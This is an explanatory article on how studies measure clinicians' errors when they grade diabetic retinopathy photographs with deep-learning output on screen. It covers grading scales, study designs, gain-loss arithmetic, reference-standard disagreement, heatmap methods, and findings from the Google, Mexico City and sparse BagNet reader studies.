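# When the AI is wrong: grading errors in assisted reading of diabetic retinopathy and other eye images

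## How assisted eye-image reading is tested, and how a loss is counted

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. About a third of people with diabetes have it, and it threatens the sight of about a third of those, according to *Variability in Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Retinal Photography* (Teoh, Wong and colleagues, 2023). The early disease usually causes no symptoms, so health services screen for it by photographing the retina. A doctor, nurse, optometrist or technician then decides from the photograph whether the patient should see an eye specialist. A deep-learning system, a program trained on large numbers of labelled images, may now give an answer as well. These systems make mistakes, and a person grading the photograph may follow a wrong answer. Researchers have studied how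 often this happens by giving clinicians eye images with AI output that was sometimes wrong.

### The disease and its grades

The signs of retinopathy are small. Microaneurysms, tiny bulges in capillary walls, appear on a photograph as red dots. Haemorrhages are spots of leaked blood, and a small round one looks much like a microaneurysm. Hard exudates are yellowish deposits of fat and protein from leaking vessels. In advanced disease, the retina grows new, fragile vessels that can bleed into the eye.

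Most current AI systems for retinopathy use grades that follow the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale. *Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales* (2003), the work of 31 people from 16 countries, introduced the scale. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO) considers an older 15-step research scale impractical for everyday use. The international scale has five grades, listed here as in Cleland's *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale* (2023), with the usual referral threshold added.

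| Grade | Findings | Referable? |
|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | None | No |
| Mild | Microaneurysms only | No |
| Moderate | Also dot or blot haemorrhages, hard exudates or cotton wool spots (pale patches of damaged nerve fibre), but no sign of severe disease | Yes |
| Severe | More than 20 haemorrhages in all four quadrants, or beaded veins in at least two, or prominent abnormal small vessels in at least one | Yes |
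| Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding into the vitreous or in front of the retina | Yes |

By convention, referable diabetic retinopathy means moderate disease or worse. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, point out that a programme with few ophthalmologists may set the threshold higher and a well-staffed one lower. The line between mild and moderate disease also varies from place to place. A single haemorrhage makes an eye moderate on the international scale, while the Scottish protocol includes both haemorrhages and microaneurysms in its lowest grade of disease. A study from Oslo, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading* (2025), used the international scale but counted dot haemorrhages as mild.

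### The images, and what AI does with them

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye in colour. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans the layers of the retina in cross-section, so it reveals swelling that a flat photograph shows only indirectly. A slit-lamp photograph shows the front of the eye, including the cornea, and is taken through the microscope that eye doctors use to examine the eye under a narrow beam of light.

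AI already reads fundus photographs without a doctor in some places. Cruz, Limaye and Christopher (2026), in *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics*, count three autonomous retinopathy systems authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, and list Australia, China, India, Singapore, Thailand and the UK among the places that have approved such screening for full or pilot use. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) explains that "autonomous" means no physician reviews the image at the point of care. HealthDay's *AI-OCT-Based System Noninferior for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI read OCT scans as a second check on patients whose photographs had suggested swelling of the central retina. The false-positive referral rate was 24.1% with the check and 69.1% without it. Routine use remains limited, and Cruz and colleagues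 report that fewer than half of the more than 400 AI tools for diabetic retinopathy have gone through clinical validation.

Authorised systems also make errors. In its main trial, the first of the three detected 87.2% of the people who had moderate or worse disease (its sensitivity) and missed about one in eight. It correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without such disease (its specificity). When the system works alone, its errors are the errors of the screening, but a clinician who reads the image with the output on screen can catch an error or repeat it.

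### Kinds of error

In a reader study, clinicians judge a fixed set of images, and researchers score their answers against a reference standard, the answer they treat as true. The standard may come from an expert panel, a clinical examination or another test. Readers judge the images either without the AI output (unaided) or with it (assisted). An image is AI-wrong if the AI output disagrees with the reference standard, and AI-right otherwise.

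On an AI-wrong image, the reader can make the same error as the AI in two ways. In an adopted false positive, both report disease that is absent or a grade that is too severe. In a shared miss, both miss disease that is present. Neither term means that the AI caused the reader's error. A reader may mistake a speck of dust on the lens for a microaneurysm without the AI, and many shared misses would have happened anyway. Over-reliance, which means following AI output when it is wrong, is therefore hard to identify from assisted answers alone. The evidence for it is how much more often readers make these errors with the AI output on screen than without it.

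A wrong output is either a natural error, which the system made on that image, or a planted error, which the experimenters wrote in place of the right output.

Natural errors are the ones a clinician would actually meet, but researchers have to take them in whatever numbers and kinds the system produces. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared the grades of a model they built at Google with a specialist consensus on 1,813 fundus photographs. They set the model to a very high sensitivity, which suits screening. At the referral threshold, their published table gives 129 errors, of which 123 are false alarms and 6 are misses. A reader study using the natural errors of such a model could measure adopted false positives fairly well, but it would have very few cases for measuring shared misses.

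Experimenters who plant errors can choose how many to include, their direction, and which images they appear on. They can also show the same image with a correct output to some readers and a wrong one to others, which keeps difficulty constant. However, planted errors can be less realistic than natural ones. A planted error may fall on an easy image where no real system would fail, and an alert reader may then reject it more readily than a natural error. Anything else on the screen, such as a heatmap (a coloured overlay marking the image regions that most influenced the output), must also fit the false answer.

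### Three designs

In the most direct design, the same readers judge the same images twice, once unaided and once assisted, so the images are equally difficult in both conditions. But by the second reading, the readers have had practice or are tired, and they may remember an image or their earlier answer. A gap of several weeks weakens memory, and if half the readers start with the assisted session, the effects of order should roughly cancel.

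In a common variant, the reader answers unaided, then immediately sees the AI output and may revise. An advantage of this design is that it records every change from right to wrong. But the reader also gets a second look at the image, which can change an answer even without AI. Readers may also hold on to their first answer more firmly than they would in a clinic where the AI output is on the screen from the start.

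Randomly assigning images to be read with or without the AI output removes the problem of memory, because each reader sees each image only once. But a reader's unaided and assisted images are then different, and chance evens out their difficulty only when there are many of them. Images the AI gets wrong are usually few. If a reader judges 100 images and the AI is wrong on 12, about six of those fall into each condition, and two unusually hard ones in the same condition make up a third of its AI-wrong images. Randomizing separately for each reader helps, because some readers then see a given image unaided and others see it assisted. However, the comparison on any single image is then between different readers, who may differ in skill.

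As a compromise, researchers can compile two matched sets of cases with the same mix of diagnoses and have readers grade one unaided and the other with AI assistance. They can match only on characteristics they can list, such as grade, age or camera, and these seldom include how hard a case is to read. For example, one eye graded moderate may have a large blot haemorrhage and another a single faint dot. Unless half the readers have the AI's help on the opposite set, any difference in difficulty between the sets will bias the estimate of the AI's effect.

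Graders can be hard to compare when they read different sets of images. In a study of the Thai national screening programme by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, which involved no assisted reading, the sensitivity of regional graders ranged from 0.41 to 0.91. But each grader read images from only one region, and the share of images with moderate or worse disease ranged from 6% to 32% between regions. The study therefore does not directly compare one grader with another.

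### Why the unaided baseline has to come from the same images

The simplest way to look for over-reliance is to compare assisted readers' accuracy on images the AI gets right with their accuracy on images it gets wrong. This comparison can mislead because the AI's errors are not random. If the images it gets wrong are also hard for people, readers will do worse on them regardless of what the AI shows.

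There is good reason to expect this in retinopathy. Krause and colleagues collected grades from the model and from three ophthalmologists who worked without AI help. Of the 125 images whose consensus grade was mild, the model graded 43 correctly on the five-grade scale, and the ophthalmologists' majority vote was correct for 38. Both were correct on more than 90% of images without retinopathy. As a result, mild images make up 32% of the model's errors but only 3% of its correct answers.

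The published tables allow a rough estimate, but they do not show whether the model and the ophthalmologists erred on the same photographs. If, within each grade, the ophthalmologists did equally well on the images the model got right and those it got wrong, their majority vote would score about 93% on the first group and about 70% on the second. That is a 23-point gap among doctors who never saw the model's output. The true gap is probably larger, because a faint microaneurysm is likely to be difficult for both model and doctor.

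The same data also show that the images the AI gets wrong are not always hard for doctors. At the referral threshold, the model wrongly called 75 of the 125 mild images referable, while the ophthalmologists' vote did so for only 20. When doctors get mild disease wrong, they tend to miss it, which doesn't affect the referral decision because neither a mild eye nor a healthy one needs referral. So on most of the model's false alarms, the doctors would have been right on their own, and following the model would have made them wrong. A study has to measure how hard the AI-wrong images are, because this depends on the model, its settings and the question readers are asked.

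### Gain, loss and the break-even point

Three quantities are easy to confuse. Write *p* for the share of AI-right images. Then:

Overall accuracy = *p* × accuracy on AI-right images + (1 − *p*) × accuracy on AI-wrong images

The right–wrong gap is assisted accuracy on AI-right images minus assisted accuracy on AI-wrong images. On AI-wrong images, the loss *l* is unaided accuracy minus assisted accuracy. On AI-right images, the gain *g* is assisted accuracy minus unaided accuracy.

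Assistance changes overall accuracy by *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*. If gain and loss are both positive, this is above zero when *p* × (*g* + *l*) > *l*, that is, when

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

If readers gain as much from a right output as they lose from a wrong one, the AI must be right on more than half the images for a net gain. If they lose three times as much as they gain, it must be right on more than three quarters.

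In an invented example, a group of readers judges 200 images. The AI is right on 170 of them, so *p* is 0.85.

| | AI-right images (170) | AI-wrong images (30) | All images (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, correct | 136 (80%) | 18 (60%) | 154 (77%) |
| Assisted, correct | 153 (90%) | 12 (40%) | 165 (82.5%) |

Overall accuracy rises by 5.5 points, and reporting only this figure would make the AI look helpful. But accuracy falls by 20 points on the images the AI gets wrong. It rises by 10 points on the images the AI gets right, so the break-even AI accuracy is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. The AI's accuracy here is 0.85, well above that.

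The right–wrong gap in the example is 50 points, which is much more than the loss. The general relation is:

Right–wrong gap = (unaided accuracy on AI-right images − unaided accuracy on AI-wrong images) + *g* + *l*

Here, 20 points of the 50-point gap existed before readers used the AI, 10 are the benefit of correct output, and 20 are the harm from wrong output. A study without an unaided baseline can report the gap but can't divide it into these parts, so it could find a large gap even when the loss is zero.

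Suppose experimenters make the output wrong half the time to get more AI-wrong images to study. With the same gain and loss, the formula now gives a 5-point fall in overall accuracy. Readers respond to each image as they did before, so the change comes only from the experimenters' choice of *p*. The overall result therefore does not apply to a clinic where the system is right nine times in ten. Even the loss may not apply there, since readers who notice many mistakes may come to trust the output less.

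The break-even point treats all errors as equal, although a patient can lose their sight if a proliferative eye is missed, while a needless referral wastes an appointment. It also depends on a loss measured on few images. For a single reader, the 20-point loss in the example is a drop from 18 correct answers to 12.

### When the experts disagree

All of these quantities depend on the reference standard, which determines which images count as AI-wrong. For retinopathy grades the standard is a human judgement, and Krause and colleagues measured how far it can shift. Three retina specialists first graded every image separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Judged against that consensus, each specialist working alone had detected between 74.4% and 82.1% of the images with moderate or worse (referable) disease. If anything, these figures overstate the specialists'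 accuracy, because the same three people had formed the consensus. A majority vote of their separate grades detected 88.1%, and the remaining 25 of the 210 referable images were identified only in discussion.

Those 25 images affect which of the model's answers are labeled "AI-wrong". By the consensus, the model missed only 6 referable images in the whole set, so it must have called at least 19 of the 25 referable. Had the researchers stopped at a majority vote, as many studies do, those 19 or more answers would have been counted as false positives, and a reader who accepted them would have been counted as adopting a false positive. With the discussion added, the same reader's answers are correct.

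Most of the disagreements were over small red dots. A retina specialist reviewed the 193 images on which the three ophthalmologists' majority vote differed from the consensus. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of them, artefacts such as dust on the lens for 20%, and disputes over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage for 16%. When there are no other findings, the distinction between a microaneurysm and a haemorrhage decides whether the patient needs a referral. The specialists said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than is usual in everyday practice. A clinician who grades as usual may therefore be marked wrong against such a standard for readings that would be considered correct in a normal clinic.

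Disagreement is wider still among readers with less training. Teoh and colleagues had four groups grade 200 photographs and measured agreement within each group with a coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.63 among retina specialists, 0.66 among ophthalmology residents, 0.54 among family physicians and 0.45 among medical students. The reference standard was the majority grade of three retina specialists. When all three differed, the most senior one's opinion became the standard, so one person's judgement determined whether the software and all other readers were counted as right on those images. The same problem arises with OCT scans when experts dispute the diagnosis.

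Whether a shared miss is counted depends especially on how researchers build the reference standard. To save effort, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues sent their expert panel mainly the images on which the human grader and the algorithm disagreed. The panel then checked a random 5% of the images on which the two agreed, and for moderate or worse disease it upheld the shared answer 96.2% of the time. The remaining few per cent made a large difference because there were so many agreed images. When the researchers extrapolated the correction to the full set, the graders' sensitivity fell from 0.734 to 0.611 and the algorithm's from 0.968 to 0.862. The graders and the algorithm had worked independently in that programme. In assisted reading, when a reader defers to the AI and misses disease, what would have been a disagreement becomes an agreement, and a panel that reviews only disagreements will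 not see the image.

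## Ten ophthalmologists grading diabetic retinopathy with grades and heatmaps

*Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), from Google, was one of the first studies of doctors grading retinopathy with help from a deep-learning model. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 fundus photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes, with the model's output on screen for some photographs and not for others. Over-reliance was part of the reason for the study. Some screeners who used earlier computer aids had repeated the machine's errors, while others had ignored its correct answers, according to Medical Xpress' *Google research shows how AI can make ophthalmologists more effective* (2019). The Google team thought doctors might avoid both mistakes if they could see the basis for a prediction.

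The doctors missed less disease when they could see the model's output. It is much harder to tell whether they also adopted the model's errors, because neither the journal abstract nor the public accounts of the study separate the images the model got right from those it got wrong.

### The readers, the images and the display

Five of the readers were general ophthalmologists, four were retina specialists, and one was a retina fellow, an ophthalmologist still training in that specialty. They used the five-grade international scale. The photographs came from EyePACS, a provider of remote eye screening, and about 70% showed no retinopathy, as co-author Ehsan Rahimy, a consultant to Google, said in Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019). The reference standard was an adjudicated grade, which retina specialists agreed on after discussion.

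In the unaided condition, readers saw only the photograph. In the "grades only" condition, they also saw a histogram with one bar for each of the five grades. Each bar's height showed how strongly the model's scores supported that grade. In the third condition, readers saw the photograph, the histogram and a heatmap.

A histogram of the model's scores shows how close the call was, which a single grade does not. If the model scores "no retinopathy" at 0.95, a reader has little reason to hesitate over the output. If it scores "no retinopathy" at 0.50 and "moderate" at 0.40, the top grade is the same, but the reader has reason to look at the photograph again.

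Sayres and Krause (2018) write in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* that the predictions came from the model in Google's earlier work on adjudicated grades, apparently the one that Krause and colleagues built. The wrong predictions were therefore errors the model actually made.

Each doctor read each image once, in one of the three conditions. Ten doctors reading 1,796 images produced about 18,000 gradings, or about 6,000 per condition if the researchers divided them evenly. About three doctors read any given image unaided, and about three others read it with each kind of help. Over so many images, differences in skill between the doctors should mostly even out.

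### How integrated gradients produces a heatmap

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method behind the heatmaps, integrated gradients. (Other studies have tried different explanations, such as the boxes around suspicious regions in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* or explanations of glaucoma referral advice.)

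The gradient, which is the rate at which the model's score changes as a pixel gets brighter, is a misleading measure of that pixel's influence when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as a single input *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input seems to contribute nothing, although the score would be 0 if *x* were 0.

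Integrated gradients avoids the problem by following the score all the way from a blank image to the photograph:

1. Choose a baseline image *x′* that contains no information and has a score near zero. For photographs this is usually a black image.
2. Create a series of images between the baseline and the photograph *x*, from black through dim versions to full brightness.
3. For each image in the series, compute the gradient of the score *F* with respect to each pixel.
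4. For each pixel, average the gradients over the series and multiply by the difference between the pixel's value in the photograph and its value in the baseline.

For pixel *i*, the contribution is

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In the example with *x* = 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the difference of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the full rise in the score.

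The contributions of all the pixels add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), the difference between the score for the photograph and the score for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of images, and completeness provides a way to check that sum. The researchers found that 20 to 300 images usually bring the total to within 5% of the correct value.

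They tried the method on a retinopathy model and overlaid the result on a grey version of the photograph. The contributions clustered on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions. Pixels around the edge of a lesion raised the score, and pixels inside the lesion lowered it. They took this as a sign that the network responds to the boundary.

### What the map can show when the eye is healthy

Suppose the model gives a healthy eye a score of 0.70 for moderate disease and gives a black image 0.01. Completeness requires the contributions to add up to 0.69, so the heatmap will highlight part of the image even though the eye has no lesion.

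This can help a careful reader, who can see that the colour falls on a speck of dust and reject the false alarm. But the colour may also fall on a faint red dot that the reader would otherwise have passed over, and may make it look more like a microaneurysm. The map is calculated from only the model and the photograph, so if the model responds to dust as it does to a microaneurysm, the two will look alike on the map.

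A heatmap can also be distracting when the model is right. For a healthy eye that scores close to zero for disease, the pixel contributions add up to almost nothing, but they may include large positive and negative values that cancel out. In the example maps in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), brightness shows the size of a contribution regardless of its sign. If software also scales each map to its own strongest pixels, a healthy eye can have patches as bright as those on a diseased one.

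Using a black baseline can also understate the importance of dark pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that a black pixel's contribution is zero, however important it is to the model, because it does not differ from the baseline. Haemorrhages and microaneurysms are dark red rather than black, but the multiplication in step 4 still gives dark pixels less weight than bright ones with the same average gradient.

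The map also does not show how the model combined what it found. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method does not cover interactions between pixels or the logic of the network. On the international scale, a grade of severe disease can depend on the number of haemorrhages in all four quadrants, and a map of individual pixels cannot show whether the model applied a rule like that. When a map looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault, and Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an empirical test that separated the two.

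### Fewer missed eyes and more false referrals

The table gives Sayres and colleagues' figures for the readers' average sensitivity and specificity for moderate or worse disease, with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns convert these into counts per 1,000 images, assuming that 100 (10%) show moderate or worse disease, close to the 11.6% in the images Krause and colleagues used.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed per 1,000 | False referrals per 1,000 |
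|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) | 20.6 (13.5–27.7) | 30.6 (23.4–36.9) |
| Grades only | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) | 12.5 (10.1–14.9) | 35.1 (29.7–40.5) |
| Grades plus heatmap | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) | 11.3 (7.5–15.1) | 40.5 (35.1–46.8) |

With the histogram alone, readers would miss about 8 fewer eyes per 1,000 than they would unaided, but would refer about 4 or 5 more people unnecessarily. With the heatmap added, they would miss about 9 fewer eyes than unaided and make about 10 more unnecessary referrals. Most screening programmes would probably accept either trade-off.

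According to the abstract, sensitivity rose "without a corresponding drop in specificity". The drop is small in percentage points, but healthy and mildly affected eyes are so numerous in screening that the false referrals added by a 1.1-point drop in specificity can equal the misses prevented by a 9.3-point gain in sensitivity. The balance depends on how common the disease is. If only 50 of the 1,000 images showed moderate or worse disease, the histogram and heatmap together would prevent about 5 misses and add about 10 false referrals. With 300 such images, they would prevent about 28 and add about 8.

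The heatmap seems to have added little to the histogram. The intervals for the two assisted conditions overlap heavily, and Sayres and colleagues conclude that the heatmap brought no further benefit in most cases. Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) did find some extra benefit in an earlier analysis of nine readers, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*. The benefit appeared on diseased eyes where the model was uncertain, on poor-quality images, and on proliferative eyes with signs that readers often missed, such as laser scars.

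On eyes without retinopathy, the heatmap condition made readers less accurate (*P* = 0.006, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the display had no effect). The abstract does not give the size of the fall. Accuracy here means assigning the exact grade, so the only possible error on a healthy eye is to grade it too high. Grading a healthy eye as mild counts as an error but does not change specificity for moderate or worse disease, so some of the extra errors may have had no effect on referrals.

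These errors could have come about in two ways. Readers may have accepted the model's false alarms because the heatmap made them more convincing, or the model may have correctly favoured "no retinopathy" while the heatmap's coloured patches led readers to suspect disease anyway. Only the first is over-reliance. Telling them apart would require the model's answer for each healthy eye.

The confidence interval for sensitivity is about 14 points wide for unaided reading and about 5 for reading with grades only. If the width mainly reflects differences between doctors, the histogram made their grading more alike. Doctors who use the same output would tend to converge whether it was right or wrong, so we can't tell whether the narrowing came from images the model graded correctly or incorrectly.

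Readers also became more confident with assistance and took longer per image, although they sped up in all conditions as the study went on. The added confidence could make an error harder to correct when a doctor has graded a healthy eye as diseased, but the published averages do not separate confidence in right answers from confidence in wrong ones.

### General ophthalmologists, retina specialists and the model

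News accounts of the study often compare the two groups of doctors with the model. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy* gives an unaided accuracy of 46.3% for general ophthalmologists and 62.3% for retina specialists, against 57.9% for the model. The article does not specify which images the percentages cover. If they covered all the images, they would mean that general ophthalmologists get most photographs wrong.

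The three percentages almost certainly give the share of *diseased* eyes, not of all eyes, that received exactly the right grade. About 70% of the images showed no retinopathy, so to score 46.3% overall, general ophthalmologists would have had to misgrade at least a third of the healthy eyes, even if they also misgraded every diseased one. In the data from Krause and colleagues, the ophthalmologists' majority vote was correct on about 97% of healthy eyes. Their model gave the exact grade on 85.8% of all images but on only 59.7% of those with retinopathy. Taly and colleagues also report 57.5% for the model and 47.5% for unaided readers, explicitly "for cases with disease".

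Errors on this measure are often small. In the data from Krause and colleagues, the model graded 135 of the 335 diseased eyes incorrectly. It was off by a single grade on 127 of them, and its grade was too high on 116. Those figures depend on the model's high-sensitivity setting, so the errors in the later study's top bars may have been different. If they were similar, a reader who adopted a wrong top bar would usually have graded the disease one step too high.

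With assistance, the general ophthalmologists matched the model's accuracy, while the retina specialists began to exceed it, according to Medical Xpress. The generalists may have copied the model while the specialists used it more critically, but the averages are also compatible with a quite different explanation.

Suppose general ophthalmologists grade 1,000 diseased eyes. At the published percentages, the model is right on 579 and the unaided doctors on 463. Suppose also that the unaided doctors are right on 30% of the images the model gets wrong, a figure invented for this example. The table shows two ways the assisted doctors could match the model.

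| | AI-right images (579) | AI-wrong images (421) | All images (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, correct | 337 (58%) | 126 (30%) | 463 |
| Assisted, copying every output | 579 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 579 |
| Assisted, no loss on AI-wrong images | 453 (78%) | 126 (30%) | 579 |

Both assisted rows have the same total. In one, the doctors gave up every correct answer they had on the images the AI got wrong, a loss of 30 points. In the other, they kept all their correct answers and used the AI's output only to correct their own mistakes.

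With assistance, the retina specialists scored higher on average than the model, so they can't have copied it every time and must have been right on some images it got wrong. But they were already right on some of those images when they worked unaided. Even if they were right on every image the model graded correctly, their unaided score of 62.3% means that at least 44 of their correct answers per 1,000 were on images the model got wrong. With the model's output on screen, they could have abandoned some of those answers and still improved overall by gaining more on the images it graded correctly. The study therefore gives no direct evidence that specialists lose less than generalists when the model is wrong.

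### When the top grade is wrong but the histogram helps

Sayres and Krause describe two images in detail. One shows proliferative retinopathy, which two of three unaided doctors missed. The model detected it, as did all three doctors who saw the model's predictions.

The other image is more unusual. The adjudication panel graded it moderate, but two of the three unaided ophthalmologists graded it as having no retinopathy. The model's histogram also had its highest bar at "no retinopathy", with a lower bar at moderate. A reader who followed the highest bar would have missed the disease, as the model did. Yet all three ophthalmologists who saw the histogram graded the eye moderate. Sayres and Krause suggest that even a lower score for moderate disease may lead doctors to examine an image more carefully.

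This account is plausible and shows how a histogram might help a reader avoid an error that a single grade would encourage. But it is weak evidence, because it compares three doctors with three others on an image that Google selected. If each doctor had a one-in-three chance of getting such an image right, regardless of the display, all three assisted doctors would be right about one time in 27. Among nearly 1,800 images, a few such results could easily arise by chance.

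Whether an image counts as AI-wrong also depends on how one turns the five scores into a grade. Krause and colleagues checked proliferative, severe, moderate and mild disease in that order and assigned the first grade whose score passed its threshold, rather than the grade with the highest score. An image that passed none of the thresholds counted as healthy. Suppose the scores are 0.55 for no retinopathy, 0.10 for mild, 0.33 for moderate and 0.01 for each of the others. Taking the highest score would grade the eye as healthy, while their method with a threshold of 0.20 for every grade would grade it as moderate. The same output could therefore be AI-wrong under one rule and AI-right under the other.

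A short histogram bar for disease can also mislead. On a healthy eye, a histogram that correctly favours "no retinopathy" may still show some evidence for moderate disease, and a doctor who looks harder because of it may find something that isn't there. This would be a false positive on an image the AI graded correctly, so an analysis limited to images with a wrong top grade would miss it.

### A randomised trial in Mexico

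Noriega, Meizner and colleagues (2021) ran a smaller experiment with a similar structure, reported in *Screening Diabetic Retinopathy Using an Automated Retinal Image Analysis System*. The 17 readers were ophthalmologists training in retina as residents at a Mexico City eye hospital. They judged whether each photograph showed referable disease. The images came from 100 patients. Three retina specialists had determined by majority vote that half of these patients had referable disease. Of the other 50, 49 had no retinopathy.

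Each reader judged 45 randomly selected images. They read 15 unaided, then alternated at random between two kinds of assistance for the other 30. In one, they saw only the system's answer, "referable" or "nonreferable". In the other, they also saw its confidence and a heatmap. The researchers made the heatmaps by a different method from Google's.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
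| Unaided | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| AI answer | 93.3% | 89.3% |
| AI answer, confidence and heatmap | 91.5% | 79% |
| AI alone | 95.2% | 90% |

Sensitivity rose with the plain answer (*P* = 0.05), though practice may account for part of the rise, since every reader did the unaided images first. Readers made about twice as many false alarms when they also saw the confidence level and heatmap. Practice cannot explain the difference between the two assisted conditions, because they alternated. As in Google's study, the extra information seems to have led doctors to find disease in healthy eyes. The trial cannot separate the effect of the heatmap from that of the confidence level, because they always appeared together. Afterwards, some readers called the heatmaps useful and the confidence bar confusing.

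Noriega and colleagues do not split the results by whether the system was right, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how many false positives readers could have adopted from it. In the heatmap condition, readers had a specificity of 79% across 136 readings of nonreferable images, which implies about 29 false positives. If the system wrongly called 10% of such images referable, in line with its overall specificity, it gave a false positive in only about 14 of those readings. Even if readers adopted all 14, about 15 of their false positives must have been on images that the system had correctly called nonreferable.

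The estimate is rough, because the 79% is an average across readers and the images differed from one reader to the next. Still, following wrong answers can hardly explain all the extra false alarms. Many more likely occurred because the confidence level or heatmap shown with a correct answer made readers doubt it.

The other conditions are less informative. With the plain answer, the readers' sensitivity and specificity were both close to the system's. Frequent copying would produce this result, but so could independent judgement with a modest benefit from the AI. At its reported rates, the system would also be wrong on only about 7 of the 100 images, so a reader would see only about one AI error among the 15 images in each assisted condition.

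Both studies raise the question of when to show a heatmap. The screening tool in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* uses integrated gradients to mark suspicious areas only when it predicts disease. Its developers cite evidence that heatmaps raise graders' confidence and accuracy but slow them down. The same rule would keep marks off healthy eyes that the tool correctly clears, where many of the extra false alarms in Mexico seem to have occurred. But readers would still see marks when the tool wrongly predicts disease.

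## Ophthalmologists looking for early retinopathy with a model wrong on a quarter of the images

Neither the Google study nor the Mexican trial reported how readers did on the images that the AI got wrong. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined this in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy for early*. Six ophthalmologists searched photographs for retinopathy of any grade, including mild, with help from a model that was wrong on a quarter of them. The researchers concluded that the model's errors did not harm the readers' decisions, but each condition included only 15 images that the AI got wrong, which is too few to rule out substantial harm.

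### How the model scores a photograph

The model is a sparse BagNet, which scores small pieces of a photograph separately and then averages the scores. Djoumessi Donteu, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, developed it from an earlier network called BagNet. It works in four steps:

1. It treats a photograph 512 pixels wide as a grid of overlapping square patches, each 33 pixels wide and starting 8 pixels after the last. This gives about 60 rows of 60 patches.
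2. It scores each patch for evidence of disease, using only the pixels inside that patch.
3. It arranges the scores in a coarse map of the retina.
4. It averages the map and converts the average into a probability of disease.

The model can give a lesion a high score and still miss the disease. In an invented example, each patch of ordinary retina scores −1, and a microaneurysm lies within 16 overlapping patches that score +200 each. The total over 3,600 patches is 16 × 200 − 3,584 = −384, so the average is about −0.11. An average of *s* gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), which here is 47%, so the model would report no disease. A second microaneurysm like the first would raise the average to 0.79 and the probability to 69%, and the model would report disease.

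The word "sparse" refers to a penalty in training. The network learns by minimising

Loss = classification error + λ × Σ |patch score|

Every score other than zero adds to the loss, so the network learns to keep most of the map close to zero. A larger λ gives a cleaner map but can make the model less accurate. The researchers picked a value that reduced accuracy only slightly.

Readers saw the BagNet's evidence as boxes around up to 12 of the highest-scoring patches. Each boxed patch's score went directly into the model's average. Integrated gradients, the method behind Google's heatmaps, instead estimates each pixel's influence on a network that has already combined information from the whole image.

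Three ophthalmologists marked the lesions they could see on 65 photographs, and 96% of the boxes contained a marked lesion. The share was 97% for moderate disease but only 78% for mild disease. The boxes were still much more precise than similar ones the researchers made by applying gradient methods to a standard network.

Like a heatmap, a box around a speck of dust can help a careful reader reject a false alarm. Boxes help less when the model misses a lesion, because it may have given the lesion a low score.

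### Six readers and three tasks

Each task used 60 photographs from the model's test set: 20 of healthy eyes, 20 of eyes with mild disease and 20 of eyes with moderate disease. In each group, the researchers included 15 that the model had classified correctly and 5 that it had got wrong, so each task contained 5 false positives and 10 misses. The model had made these errors itself, but the researchers chose how many to include.

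On its full test set of 6,956 images, the model was wrong on only 9.4%. It detected 70.9% of diseased eyes and cleared 97.7% of healthy ones, with more than four misses for every false positive. Its errors are therefore better suited to studying shared misses than those of the high-sensitivity model that Krause and colleagues tested, which were mostly false positives.

In the first task, readers saw only the photograph. In the second, they also saw the model's prediction and its confidence, and in the third they saw the boxes as well. They answered "DR" (diabetic retinopathy) or "No DR" and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, while the software timed them.

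The readers had between 4 and 17 years of clinical experience, with a median of 9. Three of them had co-written the paper and marked the lesions on the 65 photographs. None of the readers had access to the correct answers, but these three may have known that the model would be wrong on a quarter of the images, which would be a good reason to distrust it. The researchers also warned all readers that some boxes might contain healthy retina, so the readers may have been warier than a doctor in a clinic would be.

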